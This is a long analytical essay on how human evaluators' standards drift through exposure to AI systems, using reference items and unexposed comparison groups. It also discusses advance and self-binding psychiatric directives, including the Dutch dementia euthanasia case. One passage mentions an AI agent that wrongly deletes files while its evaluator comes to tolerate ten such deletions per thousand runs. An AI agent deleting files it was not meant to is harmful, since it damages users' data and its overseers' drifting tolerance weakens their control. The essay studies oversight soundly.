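Within one month, both rate the same system. This overlap helps because the employer can subtract the colleague's average from the reviewer's, which cancels out the system's quality and leaves only the difference in severity, 2 points. If the reviewer alone had become more lenient by a point, the gap would have grown to 3.

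Across months, the employer can subtract a rater's January average from the July average. If severity has stayed the same, it cancels out and the result is the change in quality. But if both raters have become more lenient by the same amount *d*, the employer gets

change in quality + *d* = 1

The agent may have improved by 1 point while the raters' standards stayed the same. Or it may not have improved while the raters became 1 point more lenient, or it may have got 2 points worse while they became 3 points more lenient. All three cases would produce the same table. As with informants, adding raters would not help if they had all drifted by the same amount.

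### Two reviewers of an AI interviewer

The recruitment firm micro1 had both problems, and could solve one of them, when it evaluated Zara, its AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 of these interviews, recorded in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Reviewers watched the recordings and scored nine aspects, such as how long the agent took to respond and whether the video froze. One reviewer scored part of every batch. A second joined in May and scored about half of the recordings from then on.

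The second reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower and did a growing share of the work, so the average of all scores stayed almost flat, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. After removing the difference between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that scores rose by about 0.10 a month, and by 0.53 over the whole period. Between early May and early August, for example, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the second reviewer's growing share of the work lowered the raw average by 0.34.

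The gap between the two reviewers varied by question, so subtracting a single number for each reviewer would not have corrected it. The second reviewer scored the agent's response time 1.40 standard deviations lower than the first did, but its conversation structure only 0.13 lower. They mostly agreed on whether the video froze, and differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. The second reviewer was more lenient about critical failures, flagging fewer of them. An employer should therefore compare raters on each question separately.

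To interpret the adjusted rise as an improvement in the agent, Zhang and Esposito have to assume that the two reviewers' standards did not drift together. They acknowledge that they could not tell such a drift from a change in the agent, but find the assumption plausible because the scoring guide did not change and the reviewers did not leave. However, keeping the same reviewers increases the risk of drift caused by exposure, since they spent months watching the same agent. The gap between the two reviewers also ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches, which is more variation than chance would normally produce, so the standards of at least one of them may have been shifting.

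The researchers had one source of evidence that did not depend on the reviewers, which was applicants' complaints to micro1's support desk. From May to September, complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems. This supports the claim that the agent improved but doesn't reliably show by how much, because applicants may also have become less inclined to complain. If the company kept its recordings, it could test directly whether the reviewers' standards had shifted by adding some recordings from March to a later batch, without telling the reviewers, and checking whether they gave the same scores.

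### One unchanged idea at Duke University

The Duke study by Zhang and colleagues included such a reference item. Their tuned system had appeared to improve until they allowed for changes in the ratings. The 63 participants were researchers, including 21 faculty members. In each of two rounds, usually some weeks apart, they rated seven research ideas related to their own field from 0 to 10. An AI system had written six of the ideas. The seventh came from a published paper by other researchers, and the system's developers had put it into the same format. The second round had six new AI ideas but the same human-written one. Participants did not know that an idea would be repeated.

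The system had a pool of 100 ideas for each participant. In the first round, it chose six using weights the developers had set by hand, for example 25% for originality and 5% for clarity. The developers then fitted the weights to first-round ratings from 41 faculty members, and the system used the new weights to choose six ideas for the second round. If the tuning worked, the second six should have been better.

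| | Average change between rounds |
| --- | --- |
| AI ideas, new in each round | +0.29 |
| Human-written idea, unchanged | +0.44 |
| Difference | −0.16 |

Under the rating model, the change for the AI ideas is improvement plus drift, and the change for the unchanged idea is drift alone, so subtracting the drift should leave the improvement. This difference of differences is slightly negative here (−0.156 before rounding), so none of the apparent gain of 0.29 remains. Without the unchanged idea, researchers could have reported that gain as a success.

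But the evidence that standards moved is weak. The rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.121). An earlier version of the paper left out three participants whose ratings were extremely inconsistent, and reported a significant rise of 0.61 among the other 57. The current version includes everyone in its main analysis. It also tries several rules for removing extreme ratings, which give rises from 0.31 to 0.48, and only one of these is significant. Removing one person lowers the rise from 0.44 to 0.31, so that person's rating must have gone up by eight or nine points.

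The tuning may also have worked a little. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of differences runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it includes a real improvement larger than the raw gain of 0.29. The study shows only that the gain could have come from the raters.

Zhang and colleagues did not identify the cause of the rise. They checked whether the rating depended on the idea's position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it, the number of days between rounds, the time of day or whether the participant was a faculty member. None of these had a clear effect. To explore whether people liked the idea better because they had seen it before, the researchers had a separate group of 24 people rate the same seven ideas in both rounds. Their ratings rose by 0.13 points on average, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that repeating the survey does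 not by itself raise ratings.

But the 24 people were also rating unchanged ideas, so their 0.13 is a second estimate of the drift. If it is a better estimate than 0.44, the AI ideas still improved by 0.29 − 0.13 = 0.16 points, about half of the apparent gain. The two estimates come from different people and mostly different ideas, and both are uncertain enough to be compatible with each other. I would not rely on either to measure how fast scientists' standards change.

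The study provides even less evidence about any one participant. The error in a single rating was 1.585 points, so by the formula for reliable change, a participant's two ratings would have had to differ by about 4.4 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.585) before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. A researcher who gave the idea a 4 in the first round would have had to give it a 9 in the second.

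### Adding people who have not used the system

Reference items can show that the reviewer's ratings have moved, but not that the agent moved them. Programmers everywhere may have become stricter after a widely reported security failure, or she may find a piece of code clearer on a second reading. The Duke study could not separate such influences because it had no comparison group of unexposed evaluators.

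Suppose an employer randomly gives the agent to half of its reviewers, after all of them have rated a set of reference items. The reference items are a random sample of last year's code. A year later, both halves rate them again. A third group, of unexposed evaluators from a similar background, rates them for the first time, like the replacement participants in memory research. Suppose also that the agent has made its users 1.0 point more lenient, that opinion in the profession has become 0.3 points more lenient, and that familiarity adds 0.2 points to an item's rating. The averages would then be:

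| | First year | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed reviewers | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Unexposed reviewers, rating again | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Unexposed evaluators, rating for the first time | – | 5.3 |

The employer does not know the three influences, but can recover each of them from the averages:

| Comparison | Result | What it isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change among exposed reviewers | 1.5 | Nothing, since all three influences are mixed |
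| That change, minus the change among unexposed reviewers | 1.0 | The agent's influence |
| Unexposed reviewers minus first-time evaluators, a year later | 0.2 | Familiarity |
| First-time evaluators' average minus the first-year average | 0.3 | The change in the profession |

The employer presumably also wants to know whether the code has improved. Suppose this year's code is 0.4 points better than last year's. Exposed reviewers would rate it 5.0 + 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 6.7, which looks like an improvement of 1.7. If the employer subtracts the exposed reviewers' change of 1.5 on the reference items, as in the Duke study, the result is 0.2. This is too low because familiarity raised the ratings of the reference items but not those of the new code. If familiarity also raised the rating of the repeated idea at Duke, the correction there was too large for the same reason.

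First-time evaluators give the right answer without any correction, because they have seen neither the new code nor the reference items before and apply the same standard to both. They would rate the new code 5.7 and the reference items 5.3 in the same session, a difference of 0.4. They should not know which pieces are new, and the employer should mix the pieces in random order so that tiredness affects both sets equally.

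Assigning reviewers at random keeps the enthusiasts from all ending up in one group, as it does when an employer introduces a system in stages. The employer will underestimate the agent's influence if the unexposed reviewers have absorbed some of it from colleagues or similar systems.

### How many raters and items it takes

In the Duke study, individual changes in the rating of the unchanged idea had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The average change of 0.44 was thus about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a study needs

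*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.198² = 7.84 / 0.0392 ≈ 200 raters

With 63 raters, the chance of detecting a shift was only about one in three, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence about whether standards moved. To compare exposed with unexposed evaluators, the employer would need even more people, about 400 in each group, because both groups' averages are uncertain.

Few employers have that many evaluators, but each evaluator can rate more items. The 24 people at Duke who re-rated seven ideas produced a narrower confidence interval than the 63 who re-rated one. Judging by the spread of their ratings, about 32 people rating seven reference items each could detect a shift of 0.44 points. A comparison with unexposed evaluators would need about 64 people in each group.

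Having more items also makes it possible to detect a change in one person's ratings. The table shows how large a change in the reviewer's average rating would have to be to count as reliable if her ratings were as inconsistent as the Duke participants'.

| Reference items she rates twice | Smallest reliable change in her average |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 1.0 point |
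| 50 | 0.6 points |

These figures assume that her inconsistencies on different items are unrelated. The employer would need about 40 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of 1 point, so a set of 50 would be reasonable.

If the reviewer only approves or rejects code, the employer can count how often she reverses an old verdict, and in which direction. Random inconsistency should produce reversals in both directions, while drift should produce more in one. If she reverses six verdicts, all from rejection to approval, the chance of all six going the same way without drift is 1 in 32. The employer needs to include pieces she once approved as well as ones she rejected. If she had rejected all of them, every reversal would be towards approval, and she would look more lenient even if her standard had not changed.

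*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of writing style, used hidden repeats in this way. Two researchers judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" in papers on language technology as annoying or legitimate. Each judged two batches, and 40 items in each batch came back later under new labels. One annotator gave the same answer on 61 of the 80 repeats and the other on 67. The first changed three verdicts to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like inconsistency without drift.

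But the second annotator found 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a later day. The repeats could not explain this rise because each phrase was repeated only within its own batch. To detect a change over a year, an employer has to repeat items from the start of that year, not only items from earlier the same day.

The time of day also affects ratings. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) identified nine people who had labelled photographs for a public dataset and whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. All nine had passed the dataset's attention checks. The paper also cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly recognised 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the reviewer rated the reference items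 at nine o'clock last year and at noon this year, the effects of tiredness could be mistaken for a drift in standards over the year.

### Remembered, outdated and unsuitable items

A reviewer who recognises a piece of code may repeat her old verdict to appear consistent, which would hide a change in her standard. She is less likely to do this if the employer leaves a year between ratings and mixes fifty reference items with hundreds of new ones. The employer could also use fresh items similar to the old ones, but would then have to rely on somebody's present judgment to show that they were equally good.

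The correct rating for a reference item can change even when the item does not. Code that looked safe last year may use a component in which someone has since found a security hole, and a research idea that was original in March may be common by September. A lower rating is then correct, and the employer should not count it as drift. Unexposed evaluators would also lower their ratings, which helps to distinguish such cases from the agent's influence. Old items may also look out of place, as old seeded errors can.

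The employer can deal with ageing items by replacing some of them every year, after evaluators have rated the old and new items together. These joint ratings link each year's ratings to the previous year's. But every link adds error, and after four equally uncertain links the total error is about twice that of a single link. The employer should therefore keep a few of the original items for as long as they remain usable.

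The most serious limit is that reference items reveal drift only in the judgments they test. If all fifty pieces are human-written, they cannot show that the reviewer has become lenient towards faults typical of the agent, such as long comments describing checks the code doesn't perform. The correction in the Duke study has the same weakness, because it assumes that opinions of a human-written idea and of AI ideas shifted by the same amount. An employer should include some of the agent's earliest output among the reference items, although it won't contain faults the agent develops later.

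The rating form can also miss things. When micro1 tested changes to its agent before releasing them, one reviewer's overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the scores for the nine aspects on the form barely moved, so the form did not cover whatever the reviewer disliked. The cause was probably a change in the agent, but a form could miss a shift in the reviewer's standards in the same way. Zhang and Esposito recommend keeping a question about the overall impression.

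Reference items could, however, have revealed the change in the evaluator who once allowed one wrongful file deletion in 1,000 runs and came to tolerate ten. Her limit concerned how often the agent failed, so the items would have had to be test reports rather than code samples. Her employer would have needed to keep an old report, for example one with four deletions in 1,000 runs, and ask her again whether she would release that version. If she had refused last year and agreed today, her answers would show that her standard had changed, but not which answer was better.

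## Medical instructions written before the impairment

When a reviewer's old standard conflicts with her new one, someone has to decide which should count. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient wants something he ruled out in an advance directive written while he still had capacity. Some directives tell doctors to ignore the patient's later objections.

### Four ways to decide in advance

The retired teacher could have prepared for his dementia in several ways. The table shows what each would achieve in England and Wales.

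| Instrument | What the teacher might write | Effect once he lacks capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal of treatment | "No tube feeding if I no longer recognise my family" | Doctors must obey it if it is valid and fits the situation |
| Request or statement of values | "I would rather be at home than live longer" | Whoever decides must consider it but need not follow it |
| Appointed decision-maker | "My daughter decides about my treatment" | His daughter decides, in his best interests |
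| Self-binding directive | "Admit me to hospital even if I refuse" | It has no binding force |

A refusal carries more weight than a request because a patient cannot make a doctor give a treatment the doctor considers inappropriate. If the refusal could lead to the teacher's death, he has to put it in writing, sign it before a witness and state that it applies even if his life is at risk. To appoint his daughter, he has to register a lasting power of attorney. She can use it for medical decisions only when he cannot make them himself.

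Psychiatric treatment is an exception, because doctors can override most advance refusals while a patient is detained in hospital under mental health law. The Mental Health Act 2025 gives these refusals more weight. Except in emergencies, a doctor will need a compelling reason and an independent doctor's certificate to give medication that the patient validly refused in advance. The Act also provides for advance choice documents, in which people record what they would want if they became seriously ill. Health-service bodies must arrange to inform people about these documents and to help them write one, and clinicians must consider the documents when choosing treatment.

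Someone can use an advance choice document to ask for early admission, but it is not a self-binding directive. Clinicians still have to apply the ordinary criteria for detention, which the 2025 Act makes stricter. The government planned to bring the Act into force in stages over about ten years.

### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

If the teacher wrote nothing about a particular treatment, his daughter has to work out what he would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies that tested how well people do this. Patients said whether they would want a treatment for an imagined illness, and a relative or other representative predicted their answer. The predictions were right 68% of the time. Representatives did no better if the patient had picked them for the role, or if the two had discussed treatment beforehand.

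That is better than chance, but William Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that assuming each patient wanted what most patients wanted was about as accurate as asking the representative. Other research suggests that relatives' predictions lean towards what they would choose for themselves. If so, the teacher's daughter would make the same kind of mistake as a colleague who applies his own standards when judging the code reviewer.

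Reading a directive does not seem to help relatives much either. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001) studied 401 people aged 65 or over and the representatives they had chosen. Some representatives saw a directive that the patient had filled in, some also discussed it with the patient, and some did neither before predicting which treatments the patient would want. Neither seeing the directive nor discussing it made the predictions significantly more accurate. A directive is therefore most useful for the situations it describes, and relatives can infer little from it about other situations.

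### Binding oneself to treatment

Self-binding directives are for patients who expect to refuse help when they need it most. People also call them Ulysses contracts, after the hero of the *Odyssey*, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release so that he could safely hear the Sirens sing. The standard example is bipolar disorder. Its episodes of mania and depression come and go, so patients can learn from past episodes how they are likely to act in the next one.

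Dutch law has allowed such directives since 2008, and a new act on compulsory mental health care, available from the state's official publications service, Officiële bekendmakingen, changed the rules in 2020. Suppose a bookkeeper with bipolar disorder gave away most of her savings during her last manic episode and wants to keep that from happening again.

She drafts the directive with the professional responsible for her care. They must describe the circumstances in which compulsory care must start and end, which care she may receive, and for how long. They might agree that if she sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights in a row and gives away more than €1,000, the hospital should admit her for up to three weeks and give her a named drug. They must also state how long the directive remains valid and which relatives to contact, and attach a care plan.

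Then an independent doctor, or another expert the rules allow, assesses whether the patient has the capacity to make these decisions. The patient, the professional and the hospital's medical director all sign the directive. The *factsheet zelfverbindingsverklaring* from Fivoor, a Dutch care provider, advises the professional to consult the director before anyone starts drafting, so that the patient does not spend weeks on a document the director then refuses to sign.

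A year later, the bookkeeper's sister notices that she is hardly sleeping and has given €2,000 to a stranger. The directive does not allow the hospital to fetch her, so her care team has to ask the public prosecutor to apply for a court authorisation. Her sister can instead alert the municipality, which has up to 14 days to investigate and contact the prosecutor. The psychiatrist who examines the bookkeeper is independent of the care provider and has not treated her for at least a year. The prosecutor may take up to four weeks to decide whether to apply.

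The court then hears the bookkeeper and must decide within three working days, instead of the usual three weeks. It applies the same criteria as for anyone else. Her behaviour must result from a mental disorder and lead to serious harm, and compulsory care must be a last resort, proportionate and likely to work. A first authorisation lasts at most six months.

She can change or withdraw the directive only by repeating the procedure, with a new assessment of her capacity and all three signatures. This stops her from withdrawing it during a manic episode, but it also means she cannot withdraw it on her own when she is well.

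### Why few people use it

Mania can develop within days, and the Dutch procedure can take more than a month. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had such a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that the patient needed treatment immediately, but the authorisation did not arrive within three days. If a crisis develops before the court decides, the mayor can order emergency care, but only when serious harm is imminent. By then the bookkeeper has missed the early treatment she wrote her directive to get.

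A directive can also fail because nobody finds it. In her directive, one patient had asked for medication to start as soon as she was admitted, but the ward learned of the document only a week later, when her outpatient team mentioned it. A psychologist recalled that delays in medication could double another patient's stay.

According to Dwang in de zorg's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz* (2024), Dutch courts issued 15,655 authorisations for compulsory care in 2023, of which an average of three a month, or about one in 430, were based on a self-binding directive. These figures don't include any patients who accepted treatment voluntarily when somebody reminded them of their directive, a benefit that one person in van Melle's study described.

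Before the 2020 reform, Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012) warned in *Choosing to limit choice* that too many detailed rules would defeat the aim of giving patients more control. A draft amendment, described in Internetconsultatie's *Memorie van toelichting*, would create a shorter court procedure and allow temporary compulsory care before the court decides. Members of van Melle's team have proposed that the patient's psychiatrist and a trusted person apply jointly, and that a judge hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. However, the independent examinations that cause the delay also protect patients from a mistaken or malicious application, so a faster procedure would weaken that protection.

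### What patients think of being bound

The largest survey of patients' opinions comes from Britain, where patients cannot yet make such instructions binding. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports on a questionnaire that the charity Bipolar UK sent to 20,134 people. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 had no clear opinion and 90 were against it.

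Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and they may have been unusually interested in planning their care. The question began by telling them that "some people think" self-binding is a good idea. It also asked about respecting a care plan that the person no longer agrees with but did not mention detention or forced medication, so some supporters may have had milder measures in mind. But many respondents had first-hand experience of psychiatric care. Of the 565 whose written reasons the researchers analysed, 34% had been in compulsory detention at least once, and the share was higher among supporters than opponents (36% against 25%).

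Of the 463 supporters of such instructions who gave reasons, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking. One wanted to die only when depressed, and described becoming a different person. Of the 65 opponents, 40% considered their thinking during an episode valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic and felt that it moved life forward in important ways, while psychiatrists regarded the mania as destructive.

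Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared studies of patients, relatives and professionals in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. German law makes advance directives binding, but whatever a patient wrote earlier, doctors may treat him against his present will only if he meets separate legal criteria. Despite legal differences between the countries, people in all three hoped for similar benefits, such as earlier treatment and more control over it. They also shared practical worries, for example that relatives might pressure the patient or that a directive might become outdated.

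Some of the differences had plausible local causes. German professionals worried most about losing the freedom to choose a treatment, perhaps because German law doesn't let them override a directive for the patient's own good. Dutch and British participants worried more about finding a hospital bed. Germany had 1.30 psychiatric beds per 1,000 people in 2021, compared with 0.79 in the Netherlands and 0.34 in the United Kingdom.

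Few participants raised philosophers' objections, such as that an earlier self has no right to bind a later one, but an objection can be sound even if few patients think of it. Scholten and colleagues conclude that most people find self-binding ethically desirable if the practical problems are solved. But several of these researchers had already proposed ways to introduce it, and the Dutch interviews included only patients who had chosen to write a directive.

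### Whether directives reduce compulsory admission

No randomised trial has tested self-binding directives, but researchers have tested psychiatric plans that record a patient's preferences for a crisis without authorising force. Alexia Papageorgiou and colleagues (2002) gave patients a booklet in which to write their wishes. Claire Henderson and colleagues (2004), and later Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013), had patients and their care teams negotiate a joint crisis plan. In France, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) had peer workers, who had experienced mental illness themselves, offer to help patients write a directive. The table shows how many patients in each trial had a compulsory admission during the following 12 to 18 months.

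| Trial | Participants | With a plan | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papageorgiou and colleagues | 156 | 19% | 21% |
| Henderson and colleagues | 160 | 13% | 27% |
| Thornicroft and colleagues | 569 | 18% | 20% |
| Tinland and colleagues | 394 | 27% | 40% |

The differences in the trials by Papageorgiou and Thornicroft could easily be due to chance. A 2019 analysis of five trials, published before the French one, found about 25% fewer compulsory admissions among patients with a plan. The results may depend on how seriously clinicians take the plan. Thornicroft and colleagues found that many care teams had drawn up the plans in routine meetings, with little attention to what the patient wanted.

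These trials cannot show how often self-binding would lead to compulsory admission. It might make such admissions more frequent while preventing worse harm. For the bookkeeper, success might mean a short compulsory admission with her savings intact. A trial of self-binding should therefore measure both the number of admissions and the harms that patients had wanted to avoid.

### Whether patients approve afterwards

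A patient who has recovered can judge whether it was right to overrule him. Gareth Owen and colleagues (2009), whose British study Bilanakis and colleagues cite, interviewed psychiatric inpatients who had regained capacity. They found that 83% approved of the treatment decisions others had made for them. The group was small, and the confidence interval runs from 66% to 93%.

Studies of everyone in compulsory care find less approval. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009) followed involuntary patients in England, and after a year 40% considered their admission justified. In a later study of 11 European countries, between 46% and 86% of patients, depending on the country, thought three months after their admission that it had been right. These figures may be lower partly because many involuntary patients had capacity all along, or had not recovered it when the researchers asked.

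Approval is also imperfect evidence that the treatment was right. Patients who felt badly treated may avoid researchers, and in the English study only about a quarter of the original group was interviewed a year later. Doctors may regard a patient as recovered partly because he now agrees with them, which would raise the approval rate. People also sometimes come to accept whatever happened to them. The bookkeeper's approval would be more convincing if she had predicted it in her directive.

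### Dworkin and Dresser on Margo

The teacher will never recover and look back, so his doctors may have to choose between what he once wrote and what seems good for him now. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She opened her novel at a different place every day, kept painting much the same picture, and liked peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

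The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), imagined that Margo had once signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, withholding them would, on Dworkin's argument, respect her autonomy. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music and avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Someone may have a critical interest in being independent or in how their children remember them. In his view, autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by such values, and because Margo can no longer do this, her last competent decision still stands.

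Dworkin insisted that saving her would violate her autonomy, but he did not conclude that doctors must always let her die. He accepted that people might find it morally unforgivable not to save someone who plainly enjoys her life.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Margo's present interests should carry more weight. People who write directives know little about what life with dementia will be like for them, and nobody is required to inform them, as a doctor must inform a patient before an operation. Many of them may not care about the shape of their whole life as much as Dworkin did. Severe dementia might even break the psychological connections that make Margo the same person who signed the directive. Margo is content, the antibiotics would help her, and she no longer understands the values for which doctors would let her die.

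Dworkin's claim that people have interests beyond their own experience is plausible. Most people think it wrong to break a promise to someone who has died, even though that person will never know. But this does not show that such interests outweigh years of contentment. People differ over how much authority they want their earlier decisions to have. Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 dialysis patients how far doctors and relatives could depart from their directives if they developed Alzheimer's. About 39% would allow no departure, and 31% would allow complete freedom. People who write directives should therefore state in them how much departure they would allow.

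Dworkin also assumed that Margo could no longer hold values, only enjoy experiences. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still hold values. A patient may be unable to plan her week but still take pride in helping with research, and be ashamed when she fails at it. If Margo now values her painting as that patient values helping, following the old directive would override her current values in favour of her earlier ones. Dworkin's argument would apply only after she had lost the ability to hold values.

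Dresser's point about poor information is strong for dementia. Research on response shift shows that illness can change the scale by which people judge their own condition, and someone who imagines dementia only as humiliation may not foresee being happy with it, as Margo was. The point is much weaker for the bookkeeper, who has been through several episodes and knows the harm they do her.

Her suggestion that Margo may have become another person has implications that few people accept. If it were true, Margo would have no claim to the savings of the woman who signed, and that woman's children would owe Margo no more than they owe a stranger. The suggestion is even less plausible for someone with bipolar disorder, who returns to her earlier opinions after each episode.

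Doctors can give weight to a person's present interests without obeying her present wishes. The manic bookkeeper wants to give her money away, but she still has an interest in paying her rent. Her directive, her welfare and probably her later opinion all favour treatment, so Dworkin and Dresser could reach the same conclusion for different reasons. They cannot agree in Margo's case, and she will never recover to say who was right. Before letting her die of a curable infection, doctors should at least have evidence that she foresaw she might be happy and wanted to refuse treatment even then.

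Under the Mental Capacity Act, an advance refusal is invalid if the person has done something "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their fixed decision. The Act does not specify whether this includes things the person does after losing capacity. If it includes them, Margo's evident enjoyment of her present life might count against her refusal.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

In 2016 a doctor in a Dutch nursing home ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Years earlier, she had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than a place in a home for people with dementia. In a later version of the request, she wrote that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. By the time she entered the home, she could no longer explain what euthanasia was. She often said that she wanted to die, but at other times she said that it was not yet bad enough.

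The doctor consulted the family and two independent doctors and concluded that the woman was suffering unbearably. She did not tell the woman what was about to happen and put a sedative in her coffee. When the woman rose during the injection, her relatives held her down while the doctor finished.

Prosecutors charged the doctor, and a court in The Hague cleared her in 2019. In April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld that decision. It ruled that a doctor may act on a written request from someone who can no longer express a will because of advanced dementia, if the request covers that situation and the other legal conditions are met. Doctors may look beyond the literal wording to establish what the patient meant, but they must consider whether the patient's present behaviour or remarks show that the request no longer fits.

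The ruling gives an earlier request much of the authority that Dworkin wanted, but with a limit that Dresser could welcome. Dutch law allows euthanasia only for unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, so a directive could not justify it for someone as contented as Margo. The doctor had found that the woman in this case was not happy, so the judges did not have to choose between a patient's earlier wishes and her present happiness.

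Her directive was difficult to apply because of its wording. She asked for euthanasia "when I think the time is right", but dementia was bound to take away her ability to make that judgment. Read literally, the request could never take effect after that. The doctor could apply it only by reading it together with the rest of the directive and what the family knew of her wishes, and another careful doctor might have read it differently.

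### Deciding that capacity is gone

Every directive for a time of incapacity depends on someone establishing that the patient is incapacitated. This is easy when the patient is in a coma, but the bookkeeper will be talking fast, feeling wonderful and insisting that she has never thought more clearly. If doctors take her word, the directive is useless, but if they treat her denial as proof of illness, she can never successfully object.

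According to Rechtbank Gelderland's *ECLI:NL:RBGEL:2022:3442* (2022), a Dutch judge must assess a patient's capacity if the patient gives adequate reasons for opposing compulsory care. If the medical report doesn't cover capacity, the judge must obtain a statement from an independent doctor or clinical psychologist. The rule does not apply when the patient's life is in acute danger or others are at serious risk.

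Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) interviewed participants in Germany for *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*. The participants feared that doctors could overrule a patient who still has capacity, or fail to treat one who has lost it. The same mistakes are possible when a patient wants to revoke her directive after a crisis. The participants proposed that a second psychiatrist also assess the patient.

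Treating early makes it more likely that patients are wrongly overruled, because more of them still have capacity when the warning signs appear. Suppose that 100 people show the signs listed in their directives, and that a psychiatrist judges capacity correctly nine times out of ten. The table compares an early trigger, when 40 of the 100 have lost capacity, with a late one, when 80 have. All the figures are invented.

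| | Rightly overruled | Wrongly overruled | Wrongly left untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early trigger, one psychiatrist | 36 | 6 | 4 |
| Late trigger, one psychiatrist | 72 | 2 | 8 |
| Early trigger, two psychiatrists who must agree | 32 | 1 | 8 |

With an early trigger and one psychiatrist, 6 of the 42 people overruled still had capacity. Adding a second psychiatrist nearly eliminates this mistake but doubles the number of people who don't get the treatment they asked for. The calculation also assumes that the two psychiatrists err independently. If both read the same file and talk to the patient's sister, the second opinion protects the patient less.

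One solution would be to apply the directive whether or not the patient still has capacity. Gergel and colleagues note that some scholars have proposed this, but that most of their respondents seemed to assume that impaired capacity was the reason for overruling them. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) rejects the proposal for these patients, who sometimes ask a hospital to detain them because they fear their own suicidal impulses. They usually keep their capacity in a crisis, and compulsory care may do them more harm than good. Lundahl and colleagues argue that an earlier request cannot justify detaining a patient if either her loss of capacity or the benefit to her is uncertain. An evaluator exposed to an AI system normally keeps her capacity too, so holding her to an earlier standard would need a different justification.

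Vague instructions make the assessor's task harder. One of the Dutch patients had written that "a bit of excitement" was still acceptable, and admitted that it was hard to tell when this became the start of mania. Another patient's sister warned the care team that the patient was becoming ill. The team replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong, but within weeks it was clear that the sister had been right. The team and the sister had applied different standards, and either could have cited a directive that mentioned only "signs of mania" in support of their view.

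The bookkeeper's limits on sleep and gifts leave less to interpretation, since her sister can count hours and euros. But she might exceed them for ordinary reasons, such as losing sleep over a new baby or giving a niece €2,000 for her wedding. She might also become manic in a way the limits don't cover, sleeping well and investing her savings in a friend's restaurant. Concrete signs are therefore best used to decide when someone must examine her, while the psychiatrist and the court still decide whether to overrule her. She could also improve the list after each episode, as one Dutch patient did by adding what she had learned to her directive, including which drugs she did and did not like.

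## Evaluation standards written before exposure to an AI system

An evaluator keeps her capacity, unlike the bookkeeper during an episode, so a standard she set before using an AI agent cannot simply override her later judgment. But she and her employer can use it to see what she would once have decided. The smallest version is a verdict on one piece of work, which she records before seeing the AI's answer. A team can write a dated scoring guide, with a rule for amending it. On the largest scale, a developer can publish a safety framework that commits it to certain safeguards before they are needed.

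### A verdict recorded before the AI's answer

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool that flagged likely ones. Some saw the flags together with the X-ray. The others recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the flags and could revise.

Radiologists who saw the tool's flags immediately accepted 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who decided first. The difference was larger for borderline cases. The tool flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Acceptance rose from 20% for findings just below that threshold to 48% for those just above it among radiologists who saw the flags immediately, but only from 25% to 40% among those who decided first. Both groups judged the same X-rays, so the larger rise in the first group probably came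 from seeing the flags before deciding.

Both groups took about 190 seconds per X-ray, and deciding first did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. Those who decided first were right 90% of the time, against 91% for the other group and 94% for the tool alone. On findings that experts seldom dispute, they did slightly better than the other group when the tool was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). The study was too small to confirm differences of this size.

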